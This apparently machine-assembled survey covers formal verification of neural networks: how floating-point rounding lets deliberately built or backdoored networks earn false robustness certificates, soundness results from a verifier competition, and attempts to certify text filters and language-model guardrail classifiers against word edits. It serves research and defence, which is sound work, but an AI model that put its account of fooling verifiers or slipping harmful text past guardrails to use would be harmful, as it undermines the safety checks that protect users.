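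Developers rarely control the order of additions. A graphics processor splits a long sum into parts and adds them in parallel, and the split depends on the chip, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once. *TAO* (2025) also lists merging several operations into one and task scheduling as causes of varying results. Some systems force the same result on every run, but this makes them considerably slower and takes considerable engineering work.

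### Certificates with real counterexamples

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found counterexamples to robustness claims that a complete verifier had made about a pretrained network. They also built networks on which an incomplete verifier gives wrong answers. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) exploited rounding inside a complete verifier's mixed-integer solver to make it accept networks with a hidden backdoor as robust.

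Even with more careful arithmetic in the verifier, a certificate can fail for the deployed program, because the program's output can depend on the hardware and software that run it. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, modified a digit classifier to have this dependence. On one graphics processor, a modified network with the same weights in both runs classified 0.11% of the test images correctly when it received them one at a time and 98.11% when it received them in groups of ten.

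They then gave their networks to ten verifier set-ups, including β-CROWN and the solver of Tjeng and colleagues. All ten certified images on a network that misbehaves at a different numerical precision from the one the verifier used, and on another that misbehaves only under certain unusual orders of addition. The second network behaved normally in all eight environments they tried, so it shows what a verifier can miss rather than a failure that anyone has seen in use. The precision failure is more worrying because many people verify in float64 and deploy in float32.

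These networks were all built to produce false certificates. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, asked what happens with ordinary networks. A Lipschitz certificate overestimates how fast the score can change, which might leave enough margin to cover rounding errors. Murray tested a certifier by Tobler, Syeda and Murray that computes in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness, which ruled out errors in its own arithmetic.

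Murray found 30 counterexamples to its certificates for each of three image classifiers, but at radii of only 0.00000004 to 0.000002. At the usual radii, from 0.141 to 0.3, an attack found no counterexample to any certificate for an ordinary test image.

Murray then altered the weights of the digit classifier to make its rounding errors about a million times larger. Its accuracy barely changed, from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. The attack refuted 24 of those certificates. On a similarly altered classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs, it refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. A better attack might refute more. Rounding is thus a minor risk at normal radii for networks that users train themselves, but a certificate for a network from an untrusted supplier may be much less reliable than it appears.

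### Rounding outward

The standard fix is to round every lower limit down and every upper limit up. In the example that starts with 100, the three additions give the intervals 100–101, 100–102 and 100–103, and subtracting 100 leaves 0–3. The lower limit is below the threshold of 0.9, so the verifier correctly issues no certificate.

If the verifier adds from left to right, however, no step needs rounding, so the interval is exactly 1 to 1. The verifier issues a certificate, although a processor that starts with 100 will output no. Outward rounding always encloses the real-number score, but it is sure to enclose the computed score only if the verifier uses the same precision and order as the deployed network.

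Szász and colleagues proved that, in every standard floating-point format, if the processor may add numbers in any order, there is some sum for which the interval misses a possible result. Sorting the numbers by size first does not help, and they suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard. CROWN and its relatives have the same problem because they evaluate their final formula with intervals.

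One can instead bound the total rounding error in advance. Murray's method certifies a yes/no classifier with two scores if

lead of the chosen answer > L · ε + E

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the lead in real arithmetic and E bounds how far rounding can move it, both at the example and at every other input in the ball. The method needs the separate term E because the floating-point network has no Lipschitz constant at all. Rounding can make its output jump by a fixed amount between two inputs that are arbitrarily close. The program also checks that no number can grow too large for the format. If the developer can run the network in float64 before deployment, the measured rounding errors give a smaller E.

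The table shows certified accuracy in percent for float32 networks. DeepPoly, from the ERAN toolkit, already accounts for rounding, and Murray ran a version of it on graphics processors for comparison. That version certified a smaller region, an ℓ∞ ball that fits inside the ℓ2 ball.

| Classifier | ℓ2 radius | Lipschitz, rounding ignored | Worst-case E | Measured E | DeepPoly, rounding ignored | DeepPoly, rounding included |
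|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle collisions, yes/no | 0.1 | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 | – | – |
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Handwritten characters, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.141 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |

The yes/no classifier loses less than one point with measured errors. The loss is largest on CIFAR-10 because E grows with the length of the input vector, while the change the certificate must allow for grows with the radius. A photograph's vector can be about 200 times as long as the certified radius. A character classifier with the same architecture, where the ratio is 35, loses about one point with the worst-case E.

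DeepPoly loses far more because it adds an allowance for rounding error at every multiplication, and these allowances build up from layer to layer. The last column makes DeepPoly look better than it is, since Murray's comparison undercounts the rounding. With its own float32 setting, DeepPoly certified at most 0.02% of images on four of five networks. In float64, accounting for rounding did not reduce what either method certified, and in float16 neither method certified any examples.

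The Lipschitz check takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per example on a laptop, while DeepPoly takes 92 to 547 milliseconds on a graphics processor. Computing the layers' norms for the CIFAR-10 network had taken tens of hours in exact fractions, but took 19.5 seconds in float64 with a proven allowance for rounding.

### Verifying the code itself

Another approach translates the network into a C program and gives it to a verifier for ordinary software, which models the rounding of each operation. The guarantee then covers the deployed arithmetic directly, provided the compiler and processor carry out the operations as written. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests eight such tools on 912 tasks, each with three ways of modelling the mathematical library functions.

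The tool CBMC gave the most correct answers, 375, but also gave 69 wrong ones in the same setting. ESBMC gave no wrong answers in two of its three settings but settled at most 162 tasks. Six of the eight tools were wrong at least once. Most errors were false alarms, although one tool, PeSCo, also declared faulty programs safe. The largest network in the collection has about 170,000 parameters, so this approach still works at a far smaller scale than bound propagation.

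### Tests with known answers

Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. On a task without a known answer, a false proof goes undetected unless another program finds a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (2024) therefore provides 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples. Each network was trained to be wrong at the planted points and robust almost everywhere else, so that the quick attacks verifiers run first would miss those points. A verifier that reports a proof for one of these tasks must be faulty.

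The 2026 competition included 60 tasks of this kind, some with planted counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, vibecheck 39, NeuralSAT 13 and PyRAT 7. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers. α,β-CROWN gave one, its only wrong answer in the regular track. Another 100 tasks encoded 3-SAT formulas with known answers, much as the hardness proofs do. The SuperSimple baseline was wrong on 14 of them and CORA on one.

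Ladner and colleagues count 1,135 wrong answers across the whole regular track. An early prototype called Agate gave 955 of them, and its developer reports a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. The other twelve programs gave 180, or about 0.7% of their answers: 94 from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum, 14 from SuperSimple, 10 from ACT, two from SobolBox, and one each from CORA and α,β-CROWN. Five of the twelve, including vibecheck and PyRAT, gave none. The count includes invalid or missing counterexamples as well as false proofs, so it does not measure unsoundness alone.

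Rounding also complicates the checking of counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that lay outside the permitted region by a tiny tolerance, so one program could prove a property while another claimed to refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026 the input must lie exactly within the region. If the output violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the program still gets its points, but the organisers do not use the counterexample against another program's proof. They run the check with one fixed version of the software, so the result is repeatable but still subject to rounding.

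The count can also miss false proofs. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer tasks, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, although it settled only 49 of 200 tasks on the CIFAR-100 networks. No program produced a counterexample, so all 200 answers earned full points. Kaulen and colleagues had warned a year earlier that this benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers, because its designers had removed most images with known adversarial examples. ACT may be good at transformers, but its answers alone are not enough to tell whether its proofs are correct.

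### Proofs that a small program can check

A verifier could instead supply a proof with every "safe" answer. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) argues for checking these proofs rather than proving the verifier correct, because a mature verifier is a complex library for several platforms and proving all of it correct is close to infeasible. A program that only checks finished proofs can be much smaller than the verifier.

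In the two-input example, the proof is the single split from before, with a bound of 1 in each case. For larger networks, each case comes with a list of multipliers, and multiplying the constraints by these numbers and adding them gives a contradiction. The checker confirms that the cases cover the whole region and does this arithmetic. The check does not depend on how the verifier chose its splits or found its multipliers.

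Marabou produces such proofs. But its built-in checker is a C++ program that itself uses floating-point arithmetic, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out, so users still have to trust that arithmetic. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* has since reported the first formally certified proof checker for neural networks.

Producing proofs slows the verifier down. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) attributes this to large proofs that fill the memory and to some shortcuts that the verifier cannot use because the proof format does not support them. The paper restores one shortcut, which replaces the network with a simpler one that covers all its behaviour. The proof then has two parts, one for the simpler network and one showing that the simpler network covers the original.

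The best algorithm in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) deletes unneeded proof steps. This shrinks proofs by 37% to 82% on average and cuts checking time by 30% to 88%, but adds 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. Ladner and colleagues list requiring proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

A checked proof rules out mistakes by the verifier, but it usually still concerns the real-number network, as did the certificates that Murray refuted.

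### Which tools account for rounding

Most widely used verifiers give no floating-point guarantee. The table largely follows Murray's survey of the tools.

| Tool | Rounding in its own computation | Rounding in the deployed network |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, CORA, NNV, nnenum, Marabou | Not covered | Not covered |
| PyRAT | Covered on ordinary processors | Not covered in general |
| DeepPoly and DeepZ, in ERAN | Covered | Covered if precision and order of additions match |
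| Certifier of Tobler, Syeda and Murray | Exact fractions, no rounding | Not covered |
| Murray's certifier | Covered | Covered for fully connected ReLU networks under standard rounding |

The sources disagree about the CROWN family. Szász and colleagues say it bounds the real-number network correctly despite rounding, while Murray lists α,β-CROWN among the tools that assume real arithmetic throughout. PyRAT's developers promise floating-point soundness only on CPUs, although the program can also use GPUs.

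A theorem prover has checked the theory behind Murray's guarantee, but the program that applies it is ordinary Python code, which Murray tested against the earlier verified certifier. The guarantee also does not cover the merged operations and special routines that many graphics processors use.

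## Certifying text filters and language-model guardrails, 2019 to 2026

Because of rounding, a certificate describes the program that runs with a small error. Text classifiers have a bigger problem, because it is unclear which input region a certificate should cover. This matters most for guardrail classifiers, the filters that decide whether a request to a language model, or the model's answer, is acceptable.

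### Why average accuracy is not enough

Alignment researchers were already asking for worst-case guarantees in 2018 because they worried that a powerful system could do irreversible damage in a single failure, even if it performed well on average on familiar inputs. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) distinguish low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic and average performance is what counts, from high-stakes settings, where one bad action can be catastrophic and the developer has to prevent the worst case.

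A filter that errs on one request in a million and handles a billion requests a day will fail about a thousand times a day even if nobody tries to make it fail. Attackers will search for the inputs that cause these failures. Ziegler and colleagues proposed adversarial training, which only addresses failures that somebody has found.

A filter with two answers is the easiest kind of classifier to certify, since it has a single margin. The hard part is stating the claim. In an image certificate, every point of the ball inherits the label of its centre. The claim one wants for a filter is that it answers yes to every harmful text, and nobody has a formula for the set of harmful texts. (A formula that worked would itself be a perfect filter.)

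### Text has no small ball

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 texts of length 20, far too many to check one by one. No simple measure of distance between texts tracks meaning either. Adding "not" reverses a sentence's meaning by changing one word, and a paraphrase may change every word without changing the meaning.

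The network converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Researchers have tried certifying regions other than an ε-ball around the embedding, because a small ball usually contains no other word and a large one consists mostly of points that correspond to no word.

### Synonyms in a box

The first substitute, from 2019, lets an attacker replace each word with a synonym. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) uses a common definition of a word's synonyms as its k nearest neighbours in embedding space within some maximum distance. A 20-word sentence with eight synonyms per word has 9^20 variants, or about 10^19.

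If a classifier's score is a sum with one term per word, certification is easy because the worst option for each word can be found separately. With nine options for each of 20 words, this takes 180 evaluations. The method fails for a neural network, which combines the words when computing its score. In 2019, two groups instead enclosed the vectors for each word and its synonyms in the smallest possible box and carried interval bounds through the network.

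The box around a word and its synonyms also contains points that are not words. Suppose a word has the embedding (0, 0) and its two synonyms have (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the score is the sum of the two coordinates, no synonym scores above 1, but the corner (1, 1) of the box scores 2. With a threshold of 1.5, certification over the box fails although every real replacement is safe.

The list of synonyms is a weak point too. Embeddings learned from context tend to put opposites such as "good" and "bad" close together, because they occur in similar sentences. Researchers can adjust the embeddings to push opposites apart, but a list that still included them as synonyms would require the classifier to give "a good film" and "a bad film" the same label. Bouri and colleagues add that many certified defences assume the defender knows the attacker's list, which is often unrealistic.

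They also consider interval methods costly and conservative, and offer an alternative based on slopes. Let Mⱼ be an upper limit on how steeply the output can change with input j, anywhere in the domain, and let Tⱼₖ be a similar limit on the second derivatives. If the input moves by δ, the output changes by at most

Σ Mⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|

Training penalises both M and T. On a Yahoo dataset, Bouri and colleagues report 90.7% certified accuracy, about 23.4% better than when training penalises M alone. They derive the limits for older architectures, recurrent and convolutional networks, but not for transformers.

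Any improvement seen with the published formula must come from the training, which produces smoother networks, because the formula's second term can only loosen the bound. M limits the slope everywhere, so the first term is already a valid bound. For example, if a function of one input has slope at most 2 and second derivative at most 4, and the input moves by 0.5, the first term gives 1 and both terms together give 1.5. A second-order bound helps if the first term uses the slope at the sentence itself. If that slope were 0.2, the bound would be 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6.

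### Counting edited words

Another region contains every text an attacker can reach with at most r edits, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one word. Randomised smoothing works for this region if the noise deletes words instead of adding random numbers.

Suppose a program deletes each word of a text with probability p, classifies what is left, and takes a majority vote over thousands of repetitions. If an attacker replaces r words, the program deletes all of them with probability p^r, and what is left is then the same as it would have been for the original text. The attack therefore changes the probability of any answer by at most 1 − p^r. If nearly all the votes on the original agree, the majority stays the same as long as p^r is above one half, which allows six replacements for p = 0.9 and thirteen for p = 0.95.

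Insertions have the same limit. An attacker who can only delete words is much weaker, because random deletion already removes those same words from the original text in some of the votes. When each word is deleted with probability p = 0.9, a 99.9% majority survives up to 58 deletions by the attacker.

For some tasks, a classifier can work from only a tenth of a text's words. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, tested this with RoBERTa, a transformer of about 125 million parameters, which they trained on texts with deleted words. Their own method deletes a larger share of longer texts, since these can lose more words and still be classified. An edit may change a text's length and with it the deletion rate, so the simple argument above no longer applies. They instead work out which of the texts left after deletion a worst-case classifier would get wrong to do the most damage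 with the fewest lost votes, which is a version of the knapsack problem.

The table compares a fixed deletion rate of 90% with a rate tuned for each range of text lengths. The radius is the average number of edits certified, counting misclassified texts as zero.

| Task | Average words | Accuracy without smoothing | Fixed rate: accuracy | Radius | Tuned rate: accuracy | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
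| Star ratings of Yelp reviews (five classes) | 134 | 69.3% | 58.6% | 0.75 | 56.2% | 0.77 |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2.35 | 88.1% | 2.77 |
| Spam or ordinary email | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 5.03 | 96.9% | 12.35 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 99.2% | 98.2% | 4.94 | 95.1% | 10.69 |

The spam filter does best, with a guarantee against 12 edits in an average email of 228 words and a loss of about one point of accuracy. Certifying an email takes 5,000 votes and about 1.9 seconds on a graphics processor, and each certificate holds with 95% confidence. Spam is probably easier to certify because the signs of it run through the whole message. A review's star rating can depend on a few words, and the average certified radius for reviews is below one.

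Huang and colleagues describe edit distance as a stand-in for attacks that preserve meaning, but it is an imperfect one. A paraphrase of an email may need a hundred edits, which puts it far outside the certified region. Changing twelve words stays within the region and is enough to change what a message is about. If the correct answer also changes, the certificate guarantees that a filter that classified the original correctly will misclassify the edited message.

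### Checking shortened prompts

In 2023, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues proposed a certificate that suits filters better because it certifies only the "harmful" answer. Their procedure runs a safety filter on the prompt and on copies with up to d words removed, and flags the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If somebody adds up to d words to a harmful prompt, one of the copies is the original, so the procedure flags the altered prompt whenever the filter flags the original. The proof doesn't depend on how the filter works, so it holds for a network of any size.

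The number of checks depends on where the extra words may be. If there are at most d and they are all at the end, d + 1 checks are enough. If up to three may be anywhere in a 100-word prompt, there are 166,751 copies to check. Each check also adds a chance of a false alarm. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts would flag about 19% of harmless prompts after 21 independent checks. Copies of the same prompt are alike, so the real rate should be lower, but it can't fall below the 1% for a single check. The guarantee also depends on the filter classifying the original prompt correctly, which it does not prove.

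Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, also shorten the text, but for speed, and they then use smoothing on GPT-3.5, a closed model that they could only query. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model cuts the text down to its most informative words.
2. The program hides a random share of these words and fills the gaps with synonyms, 1,000 times over.
3. It groups the variants by meaning and discards all but the largest group.
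4. GPT-3.5 classifies the variants that remain, and the majority wins.

If a text has n words and each variant keeps s of them, a change to d words affects at least one kept word with probability

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words out of n. Wang and colleagues bound the shift in the vote by γΔ. The factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much a change to a kept word can matter. With 20 words of which four stay, Δ is 0.37 for two changed words and 0.51 for three. For a yes/no question with a 95% majority, γ = 1 certifies two changed words and γ = 0.8 certifies three.

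The average certified radius was 1.58 words on sentences from film reviews, 3.51 on news items and 1.16 on mathematical word problems. An older method that replaces words with blanks reached 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80.

The radii are better read as estimates. A value of γ below 1 is valid only with a proof that covers every possible change, which an average over samples does not provide. The proof also assumes that the filled-in words depend only on the visible words, but the synonyms of a hidden word depend on that word, which the attacker may have changed. Finally, the radius counts changes to the shortened text, but an attacker edits the full text and could change which words the language model keeps.

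### Boxes around paraphrases

The safeNLP benchmark, which supplied the sentence classifiers in the annual verification competition, builds its regions from paraphrases. It uses two collections, one of questions about whether the user is talking to a robot and one of medical queries. Kaulen and colleagues explain that European law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when asked, so failing to recognize the first kind of question has legal consequences.

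For each sentence in the protected class, the designers created variants by changing characters and words and by having a language model rewrite the sentence. A second language model mapped each variant to a point with 30 coordinates, and the smallest box containing these points became the input region. The classifier under test has 128 hidden ReLUs.

In 2025 α,β-CROWN proved 433 boxes safe and found counterexamples in the other 647 (60% of the total), although the designers had trained the networks against attacks inside such boxes.

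The language model here turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the proof covers the classifier only for lists inside a box. The proof does not cover the language model, so nothing limits how far a new paraphrase can move the numbers, and the paraphrase can land outside the box. A counterexample is also a list of 30 numbers, and there may be no sentence that produces it.

### Certifying only the last layer

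In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to guardrail classifiers built on much larger models. Developers usually test such filters by red-teaming, in which people or programs try to get harmful text past them, but failed attacks don't prove that no attack can succeed.

They trained three classifiers themselves, from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Each turns a text into a long list of numbers x, its internal representation, and the last layer computes the score

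f(x) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The answer is yes, meaning harmful, if the score is above the threshold τ. Since σ always rises with z, the lowest score over a region occurs where z = w·x + b is lowest. If the region is a box in which coordinate i lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, the minimum is

z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

The box passes if σ(z_min) > τ. This check applies the exact formula for linear classifiers to a box in the network's last layer, and it takes one pass over the coordinates. Training and checking all three classifiers took about four hours of GPU time.

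Kezins and colleagues took the representations of 10,000 harmful texts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated hate speech, and drew either one box around all of them or several boxes around dense clusters. They first rotated the coordinates to line up with the directions in which the representations vary most, which makes the boxes fit more tightly. The program rotates the weights in the same way, so the scores do not change.

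Whether a box passes can depend on how closely it fits the texts. Let z = 2x₁ − x₂ and τ = 0.8, so that the classifier outputs yes only when z is above 1.39. Two harmful texts have the representations (1, 0) and (2, 1.5), with z equal to 2 and 2.5, so the classifier flags both. The upright box around them fails because it has a corner at (1, 1.5), where z is 0.5 and the score is 0.62. A box lined up with the two points shrinks to the segment between them, and it passes because z never drops below 2 there.

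None of the real configurations passed. For each classifier, the single box and at least one of the boxes around clusters each contained a point that the classifier classifies as harmless. This held at the threshold that best balanced errors on 200 test texts and at a lower one, just low enough to catch all 100 harmful texts among them.

Kezins and colleagues also fitted a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the harmful representations. A weighted sum of Gaussian variables is Gaussian, so for a component with mean μ and covariance Σ, z is Gaussian with mean w·μ + b and variance wᵀΣw. A standard formula then gives the share of this distribution above the threshold, which they call the certified coverage.

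| Classifier | Balanced threshold | Harmful test texts flagged | Lowest score among the 10,000 | Boxes | Coverage, balanced threshold | Coverage, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85 of 100 | 0.002 | Fail | 90% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 100 of 100 | 0.003 | Fail | 80% | 80% |
| BERT | 0.48 | 86 of 100 | 0.070 | Fail | 55% | 100% |

The two thresholds are the same for Llama. The lower threshold improves coverage for BERT and GPT-2, but BERT then flags 59 of the 100 harmless test texts and GPT-2 flags 83.

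### The looseness moves to the specification

The minimum over each box is exact, so there is no relaxation gap. Whether a failed box is relevant to real texts depends entirely on how well the box describes harmful texts.

The table shows that each classifier failed on real texts, giving some of the 10,000 harmful ones a score near zero. The single box contains all of these texts by construction, so it had to fail, and running the classifier on the texts would have revealed this. The failures in the boxes around clusters are harder to interpret. The clustering method can leave outlying texts out of every box, so the points that failed there may not correspond to any text.

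The formula could not have added much to such a test, because a linear function takes its lowest value over a convex region at one of the region's corners. The smallest convex region containing 10,000 representations has some of those representations as its corners, so certifying it amounts to running the classifier on the 10,000 texts. A box is larger than this region, and the extra space is a guess about where other harmful texts might lie.

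In many dimensions, the box adds a lot of extra space. Llama's representations have 4,096 coordinates. If these vary independently and evenly between their limits, and the weights are about equal in size, the worst corner is about 110 standard deviations from the average z, and no text would come near it. The real weights may be concentrated in a few directions, which would make the corner less extreme, but a good classifier could still fail certification on such a box.

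Some boxes also contained harmless texts. Kezins and colleagues built boxes from 9,900 harmful texts and checked how many of 100 new harmful texts and 100 harmless ones fell inside. The single GPT-2 box contained 83% of the new harmful texts with a precision of 56%, so between 44 and 65 of the harmless texts were also inside it. To pass, GPT-2 would have had to flag all of those harmless texts.

Llama's box, by contrast, contained only 23% of the new harmful texts, so even a passing result would not have covered the other 77%. Using several smaller boxes raised the share contained to 28% at most. Llama was the most accurate of the three classifiers, but its harmful texts were the hardest to enclose. No box was built for kinds of harm missing from the 10,000 texts, such as help with weapons.

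The coverage figures avoid the extreme corners, but they are averages over a fitted curve, and an attacker does not draw texts at random from that curve. The fit is also doubtful. At the balanced threshold, BERT flagged 86 of 100 harmful test texts, whereas its fitted curve implies 55%. Llama flagged all 100, whereas its curve implies 80%. Either the curves fit badly or the 100 texts were not typical. Counting how many of the 10,000 texts score above the threshold would measure the same share without assuming any curve.

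Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that they verify only the last layer and cannot turn a failing point back into text. Although their title refers to formal guarantees for guardrail classifiers, their method gives exact answers about regions whose connection to harmful text is only empirical. Earlier methods lost precision inside the network, whereas this one loses it in the choice of region, before the calculation starts, so a better verifier cannot recover it.

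### Carrying bounds through attention

The alternative is to start from the text and bound the whole network. Kezins and colleagues reject this because relaxation errors build up with depth until the bounds are useless. Attention layers make the problem worse. For each token, they compute a weighted average over all the tokens, with weights that also depend on the tokens, so a verifier has to bound products of two uncertain numbers.

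A verifier for a transformer also has to track that the attention weights add up to 1. If two tokens both have the value 1, their weighted average is always 1. But a verifier that knows only that each weight lies between 0.3 and 0.7 bounds the average between 0.6 and 1.4. With 100 such tokens and weights between 0.005 and 0.02, the bounds are 0.5 and 2. The next layer starts from these wider ranges. Linear bounds can recover some of the lost precision, but a change to one word still reaches every token within a single layer.

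The competition tested this approach on two vision transformers, image classifiers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. Kaulen and colleagues report that the models classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. α,β-CROWN certified 125 of the 200 selected images, and the next best program certified 83.

Verifiers have handled somewhat larger transformers when very few inputs vary. Three programs completely solved the benchmark of image generators with five inputs. It includes a vision transformer, and all of its networks have at least 500,000 parameters.

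Standard-size BERT has about 110 million parameters, roughly 1,400 times as many as the larger of the two image classifiers, and Llama-3.1-8B has about 100,000 times as many as that classifier. Of the methods that cover a whole language model, only those that treat it as a black box have been applied to models this large. Smoothing, one such method, certifies RoBERTa's majority vote against a dozen edits to an email but requires thousands of runs per message.
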